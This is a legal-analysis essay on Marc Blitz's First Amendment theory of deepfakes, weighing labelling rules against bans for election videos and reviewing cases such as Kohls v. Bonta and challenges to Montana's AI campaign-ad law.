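Blitz finds the same reasoning in a free-speech case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). A hackers' magazine had published code that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that programmers communicate through code, but it also treated the program as a tool, like a skeleton key, and upheld a law against distributing it. The government could still protect property even though the key was written in readable text, and Blitz argues that it should likewise be able to protect records even though people use video in art and argument.

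Blitz admits that a decryption program opens a lock, while a deepfake, like speech, changes what somebody believes. He replies that a reliance interest can justify regulation even when no physical act is involved, and he offers the forged register as evidence. So *Corley* adds little for a reader who doubts that the register and the home video are alike.

The Fourth Amendment cases help Blitz more on expectations. The Supreme Court once considered a hypothetical in which the government announced on television that it would search any home without a warrant. People would stop expecting privacy at home, but the Court suggested that judges should still protect it. By the same reasoning, viewers would not lose their claim to reliable video just because fakes became common. This is a good answer to the charge that trust in recordings is no longer justified. But it means Blitz cannot rely on Post's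 description of existing conventions and has to argue that some are worth defending.

The remedies also differ. A court order requiring the police to get a warrant restores much of the lost privacy by itself, because the court controls what the police may do with the evidence. Upholding a deepfake law restores trust in video only if the law stops forgers.

AI tools are far easier to get now than in 2020. Stewart and Littau (2026), in *The Right to Lie with AI?*, describe them as widespread and accessible. This wider access makes Blitz's argument less convincing for clips that strangers post than for live video calls. He had already conceded that one could plausibly call viewers "unjustified" for treating a YouTube or Facebook video as non-testimonial evidence. A video call from someone who looks like one's sister is different, because constant doubt would defeat the point of calling.

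Existing law covers some of Blitz's clearest cases. Someone who swaps a file in a shop's camera archive, for example, is breaking into another person's computer. His theory would add something to existing law when a caller fakes a friend's face only to pry, because impersonation laws usually require a benefit or a harm. It would add the most for posted clips, where reliance is hardest to defend.

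### Retreating to authenticated sources

Viewers could also protect themselves by trusting only recordings that someone vouches for. They might rely on their own cameras, or on the life logs that Chesney and Citron predicted. The government would then protect those logs against forgery and leave everyone free to fake ordinary video.

Blitz replies that this asks too much of audiences. He borrows the legal scholar Anthony Amsterdam's observation that anyone can escape surveillance by "retiring to the cellar" and sealing the windows. A person who has to do that has lost her privacy, and Blitz thinks a viewer who must investigate every clip has likewise lost the use of video. He also doubts that technical fixes will last. Rini, drawing on Hany Farid, warned of an arms race in which forgers stay slightly ahead of detection software.

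The strength of the reply about burdens depends on how much effort checking takes. Blitz accepts that authentication would be a fair substitute if it were about as easy as trusting video used to be. If a phone could quickly confirm a recording's origin from a mark of authenticity, his reasoning would favour protecting that mark over policing every fake. He proposed something similar in 2018, when he compared the government's role to that of copyright law, which protects the digital locks that private companies invent.

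The arms-race argument applies better to software that looks for signs of forgery than to a log used to verify genuine footage. It is also a problem for Blitz's preferred remedy, a duty to label deepfakes. He admits that this duty can work only if regulators have some way to identify unlabelled deepfakes, so it can't be enforced if detection fails.

### Genuine footage that misleads

The *Christian Times* story included an unaltered photograph of a man standing behind ballot boxes. It had appeared in the *Birmingham Mail* and showed an election in Britain, not Ohio. The lie was in the caption, so under Blitz's distinction it was testimony, and *Alvarez* would presumably protect it unless it caused a recognised harm. Yet the photograph worked as evidence in the way that worries Blitz, because readers felt they could see the ballots for themselves. A rule against altered images would not cover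 it. His 2018 idea about disguised sources might, but only because the newspaper was also fake.

Misleading cuts are another difficulty. An editor who shortens an opponent's speech may change its meaning by removing a sentence, even though every remaining frame is authentic. She can defend the cut by saying that busy people watch only short clips. Blitz recognises that officials' views of the candidate may affect whether they find the cut misleading. He therefore favours a rule, taken from the election-law scholar Richard Hasen, that would require the editor to disclose only that she altered the video. Officials would not have to make a political judgment, but because almost everyone edits video, viewers would learn little from the label about which cuts distort.

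A camera can also record a staged event faithfully. The makers of the nature documentary *Winged Migration* used milk and vegetable dye to recreate the sight of a bird caught in an oil spill. Blitz thinks the government should generally leave such choices to documentary makers. But if Alvarez hired a Reagan lookalike and filmed a staged ceremony, the unaltered video would deceive people just as a deepfake would. Blitz's category of counterfeit surroundings could cover that video, while a law written only for AI or edited footage would not.

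### Later work and reception

In *The Right to an Artificial Reality?*, Blitz (2021) turned to freedom of thought and the fiction of Philip K. Dick, whose characters often discover that their world is a simulation. Blitz suggests, in a footnote to the Yale article that cites this piece, that people might have a right to deceive themselves with virtual reality or deepfakes, even if nobody else has a right to deceive them. This fits the rest of his theory, since a person who chooses an illusion is not relying on it as a record.

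The media-law scholar Jared Schroeder reached a similar position at about the same time. As Blitz describes it, Schroeder would let the government regulate deepfakes that damage the flow of information needed for democratic debate but would protect those that parody or challenge ideas.

Some writers still compare deepfakes to lies. The Free Speech Center's *Dealing with deepfakes* describes them as "essentially lies" and therefore protected unless they involve criminal behaviour. Stewart and Littau also start from *Alvarez* in their review of state election laws, and find strong protection for false political speech made with AI.

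## A deepfake of a candidate: labels, bans and the courts

Suppose a man posts a realistic deepfake of a candidate for governor six days before the election. In it, she seems to tell a room of donors that she will close half the state's rural hospitals. She never said so, but as a legislator she voted to cut the hospitals' funding, and the man calls his video a parody of that vote. Under Blitz's theory, the video deserves less protection than a false rumour about the same speech, because viewers take it for a real recording. But the video also concerns an election, and every justice in *Alvarez* feared letting officials decide what is true about public affairs.

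### Three proposals

In *Counterfeit Campaign Speech* (2019), the election-law scholar Rebecca Green proposed a ban on deepfakes like this one. Blitz reports that she worried campaigns and their sympathisers would fake footage of their opponents. Texas and California soon adopted bans of this kind. The Texas law makes it a crime to create a deepfake video and have it published within 30 days of an election, if the creator means to injure a candidate or influence the result.

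In *Deep Fakes, Bots, and Siloed Justices* (2020), Richard Hasen proposed a "truth in labelling" law that would require websites and social media platforms with many users to mark altered videos as "altered". The man could still post his video, and it would stay online with the platform's label.

Jared Schroeder's principle protects parody but not damage to democratic debate. The hospital video makes a point about the candidate's vote, which is a reason to protect it, but it also gives people false evidence of what she said to donors, which is a reason not to. The principle does not settle which reason should prevail.

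### Why Blitz doubts the commercial route

Hasen defends his proposal with *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements. The Supreme Court held that the government may make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell, if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception. This test is much easier to satisfy than strict scrutiny, which courts often apply when the government tells people what to say.

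Blitz agrees with Hasen that a label would be factual, since either somebody used AI to alter the video or nobody did. He doubts that *Zauderer* applies, because the man who made the hospital video isn't selling anything. Hasen answers that the platform hosts the video as part of its business, which makes the label a commercial disclosure. To show how far this stretches the idea of commercial speech, Blitz imagines Congress ordering social media companies to check every claim to a military medal against an official list and mark the false ones "inconsistent with government records". He thinks courts probably wouldn't call that a commercial disclosure, because a boast on Facebook is no more commercial than Alvarez's at the water board. He also cites *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to a notice unrelated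 to the speaker's own services.

Blitz accepts that existing law would not let the government make platforms label a deepfake if it were legally the same as a lie. His case for labels depends on the claim that a faked recording is different from a lie.

### Neutrality first, then intermediate scrutiny

Blitz places deceptive deepfakes in a First Amendment "middle ground" with other acts that are partly expression and partly something else. Protesters who march through a busy junction, for example, are expressing an opinion and also blocking traffic. The police may clear the junction as long as they don't single out marches against a war. Similarly, the government could regulate the man's passing off the video as a real recording, but not his opinion of the candidate.

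A deepfake law would therefore have to be viewpoint neutral, meaning it could not favour or disfavour speech because of the opinion expressed. Blitz takes this requirement from *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), in which the Supreme Court held that the government may not single out messages it dislikes, even within a class of speech it may punish. The government may ban threats of violence, for example, but it may not limit the ban to threats made by opponents of a war. A law that treated a deepfake flattering the candidate differently from one damaging her would face strict scrutiny and almost certainly fail.

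A neutral law would usually face intermediate scrutiny, as the ban on burning draft cards did in *United States v. O'Brien*. Blitz expects the government to prove an important interest easily, because it can point to both truth decay and trust decay. The result would then depend on whether the law restricts substantially more speech than it needs to. A ban would stop the man from using the hospital video to attack the candidate, which a label would still let him do. Blitz thinks that courts should strongly prefer labels and that the duty to label could apply to people who create and post deepfakes as well as to platforms.

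Even a labelling rule might fail if viewers could easily spot fakes themselves or with a platform's help, because the government would then be compelling speech to tell people something they could find out anyway. But regulators also need some way to identify unlabelled fakes. Blitz's preferred remedy therefore makes most sense in a rather narrow set of circumstances, when experts can detect fakes but detection is too slow or difficult for an ordinary voter.

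Blitz writes that labelling laws for election deepfakes, and "even prohibitions", may survive to the extent that voters rely on social media videos for information.

### More room than Breyer's test

Justice Breyer applied intermediate scrutiny to the lie in *Alvarez*. Blitz argues that his own framework would give the government more room to regulate deepfakes than Breyer's test would in two situations. If a law targets only fabricated evidence, such as a clip passed off as security camera footage, and does not interfere with art or argument, he thinks the First Amendment may require only viewpoint neutrality. He would also apply intermediate scrutiny to laws against fakes about public affairs, whereas Breyer suggested strict scrutiny for laws on false statements about subjects like history and religion. Blitz compares such a fake to a forged business record, which the government may punish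 even when the record bears on a public controversy.

The difference over public affairs may be smaller than Blitz supposes. Breyer applied his milder test to "easily verifiable facts", and his list of exceptions does not mention elections. What a candidate said to donors on a particular evening is closer to a verifiable fact than to a dispute about history.

Breyer and Blitz also protect deception for different reasons. Breyer thought some lies do good. Blitz sees no First Amendment value in tricking viewers with false evidence, and he protects deceptive deepfakes only to give "breathing space" to people who use the same software for art or argument. Justice Alito reasoned the same way about lies in his dissent.

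### Would officials enforce the law fairly?

Alito doubted that a neutrality requirement could stop officials from punishing the lies they disagreed with, and Chesney and Citron had a similar worry about deepfakes. Blitz replies that officials would have an easier question to answer under a deepfake law. People who disagree about how the economy did under Obama and Trump will also disagree about which accounts of it are false, but they should be able to agree on whether a video came from a camera or a computer, just as people of different politics can agree that a supposed Picasso is a forgery.

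A prosecutor could still target unlabelled videos from only one party. Blitz points out that a prosecutor could abuse a law against blocking traffic in the same way, and courts do not strike down traffic laws for that reason. They intervene when they see evidence of selective enforcement, or when they conclude they cannot reliably detect it.

This is a good answer for a rule that depends only on whether somebody altered a video. It is weaker for a law that also depends on whether the video would fool a reasonable person or hurt a candidate's chances, because an official's view of the candidate may affect both judgments.

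### Parody and other art that deceives

The man's claim of parody raises a separate problem, because some art works only if the audience is fooled for a while. The marketing of *The Blair Witch Project* (1999) convinced many viewers that the film was a documentary about missing students. The actor Joaquin Phoenix spent eighteen months pretending to have given up acting for hip hop. Blitz thinks the government should hardly ever interfere when people have invited the deception, as visitors to a wax museum do. Otherwise, he would require neutrality and intermediate scrutiny as usual, and ask how far people relied on what they saw. The government may have little interest in stopping a trick that the artist quickly corrects. But if viewers predictably rely on the fake, its maker cannot escape regulation by putting it in an artwork.

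The word "parody" would matter less than what viewers see. Few people will base their vote on the candidate's speech if she bursts into song after ten seconds. But if a caption is the only sign that the video is a parody, other users may repost the video without it.

Blitz also considers a deepfake in which a candidate speaks words that she actually wrote on social media. Although the recording is fake, the quotation is accurate, so the deepfake's maker could say that he was drawing attention to the truth. With a label, he could still make that argument but could no longer pretend that a camera had recorded her saying the words.

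### The case against state election laws

Stewart and Littau are more doubtful about the state laws. They cite a count of at least 20 states that had passed laws on deceptive AI in elections by mid-2025. After reviewing the laws' disclaimers, parody exemptions and provisions for stopping publication, they conclude that most face significant First Amendment obstacles under *Alvarez*. They would prefer that AI companies watermark their tools' output and that online services label it. Ari Cohn, a free-speech lawyer then at the think tank TechFreedom, raised First Amendment objections to federal proposals when he testified to the Senate Rules Committee in September 2023.

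Two of Stewart and Littau's examples help to show the difference between deception and argument. In 2023 Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign circulated images, apparently made with AI, of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci. The campaign mixed them with genuine pictures, as Blitz's imagined Alvarez does with the footage of Reagan. In Georgia, a state senator who supported a bill to ban election deepfakes used AI to make two of its opponents seem to speak in its favour, and showed the result to a committee. The demonstration worked only because the committee knew it was fake. The bill would have made creating or distributing AI content with intent to manipulate an election a felony, punishable by at least two years in prison. It died without a vote in the state Senate.

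### *Kohls v. Bonta*

A California case has tested many of these arguments on a real video. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", published a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Vice President Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it a parody, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Elon Musk reposted the video, and Governor Gavin Newsom responded that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. That September Newsom signed two election deepfake bills, AB 2839 and AB 2655, and Kohls sued within minutes.

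AB 2839 allowed anyone who received "materially deceptive" election content to sue over it. The law covered fakes that a reasonable person would take for "an authentic record" and that were likely to harm a candidate's reputation or prospects, or to falsely undermine confidence in an election. Satirists could post such fakes if they added a prescribed label. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California provisionally blocked the law in October 2024. In August 2025 he permanently barred California from enforcing it against Kohls and two other plaintiffs, including the satirical site The Babylon Bee. He explained his reasons in the *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025).

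California argued that AB 2839 regulated only content that purported to be an authentic record of real events, which is close to Blitz's distinction. Mendez treated this as a line between true and false speech, and so as regulation of content. He also found viewpoint discrimination, because the law punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. Both sides agreed that the ban had to meet at least strict scrutiny, so the ruling does not show how a court would respond to Blitz's argument for a milder test.

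Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections. He mentioned the robocalls, supposedly from President Biden, that urged people not to vote in New Hampshire's 2024 primary. But he held that the state had less restrictive options. It could rely on defamation and privacy law, pay for public education, encourage fact-checking, or limit the ban to falsehoods about matters such as when and where to vote. He cited the free-speech scholar Eugene Volokh on that last option, but did not cite Blitz at all.

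The ruling on labels is a bigger problem for Blitz. California compared its label to the disclosures in campaign finance law, which courts judge more leniently. Mendez held that forcing satirists to add a label also requires strict scrutiny, relying partly on the same 2018 decision that Blitz uses against Hasen. The required text was large enough to fill the screen in many videos, and he wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". Smaller type would not have saved the rule, because the rule would have singled out satire while requiring no label on more harmful fakes. He did not decide whether a state could require a modest label on every deceptive deepfake, but his reasoning about compelled speech would make such a law hard to defend.

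Mendez also quoted the line that every person must be "his own watchman for truth", and wrote that free-speech principles "do not waver when technological changes occur". Blitz would apply the first point only to words, and his argument from equilibrium adjustment conflicts with the second. But AB 2839 would probably also fail his test, because it was not viewpoint neutral. It would have allowed a candidate's supporters to post a fake medal ceremony to win him votes.

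At the hearing, California's lawyer would not say whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video, and Mendez held that the law was also too vague. This casts some doubt on Blitz's confidence that officials can apply a deepfake law without political judgment. But the law was unclear mainly in its tests for deception and electoral harm, and nobody disputed that the voice was artificial.

AB 2655 put duties on large platforms instead. In a separate *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), the same court held that the law conflicted with Section 230, the federal law protecting platforms. A state that enacted Hasen's proposal might face the same objection, although Congress could write an exception. California appealed in September 2025. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute describes appeal arguments about AB 2655 and had reported no decision by August 2026.

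### Montana and other states

A 2025 Montana law requires a disclaimer on certain AI-generated political ads that campaigns run within 60 days of an election, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). It covers ads that depict a candidate or party with intent to injure their reputation or otherwise deceive a voter. The Montana Legislature justified the law partly by comparing a deepfake to a video in which someone speaks "under threat". In that comparison, the candidate is the victim, while Blitz is concerned with the viewers. A label helps misled viewers more than it helps a candidate who objects to the use of her face.

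A political committee associated with Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, sent out mailers with AI-generated pictures attacking legislators' votes. Some pictures showed candidates holding pride flags, and another showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills from a gas pump, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026). Candidates and their allies filed complaints. In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters barred the state from enforcing the law against Bartel and the committee, as Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*. On Blitz's theory, the gas pump picture needs no regulation, since nobody would mistake it for a record of an event. The flag pictures are a harder case, because a voter might believe that the candidate really held one.

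Kohls and Mary Franson, a Minnesota legislator, challenged that state's law in September 2024, and a federal judge refused to block it in January 2025. New Mexico also requires labels on some deceptive political advertisements. The Babylon Bee's *Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Supporting Memorandum* (2026), filed in August, asked a federal court to stop the state from enforcing that requirement.

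### A ban and a label under three tests

A legislature could avoid some of California's mistakes by treating flattering and damaging fakes alike. It might ban people from posting, in the 60 days before an election, a realistic deepfake of a candidate that they mean viewers to take as genuine. Or it might let them post such a video only if the word "altered" appears in a corner of the screen. Kennedy and Breyer never considered laws like these, so the results under their tests have to be inferred from what they wrote about Alvarez's lie.

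The ban would probably fail Kennedy's test. Losing votes is not a harm the law has traditionally recognised, so the state would have to satisfy strict scrutiny. Its best argument would be that six days is too short for the candidate's denial to reach everyone who saw the hospital video. If the video defamed her, the state could punish it, but she could already sue. The label restricts less speech, but a court that agreed with Mendez about compelled speech would apply strict scrutiny to it too. The state could then lose because it or the candidate could publish a correction without making the man say anything.

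The label requirement would have a better chance under Breyer's test. It burdens the man only slightly, and officials can enforce it without judging his politics. The ban would be harder to justify because the state could require a label instead and because Breyer feared that prosecutors would single out unpopular speakers. He might have wanted proof that the fake caused some specific harm or was likely to affect people's votes. A court could also decide to treat campaign speech like speech about history and religion and apply strict scrutiny to both laws.

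Blitz's test is the most favourable to the label. This conclusion requires less inference than the others, because he writes that labelling rules may survive for election videos. The man could keep the hospital video online and go on calling it a parody, provided he marked it as altered. He might still win an exemption if the joke was so obvious that nobody would rely on the video, or if a label would ruin the joke. Blitz leaves open whether a ban could survive too, but his preference for labels suggests that it should fail wherever a label would work. A state might have a stronger case for a ban covering only the last few days of a campaign if it could show that voters overlooked labels or that people who reposted the videos cropped the labels out.
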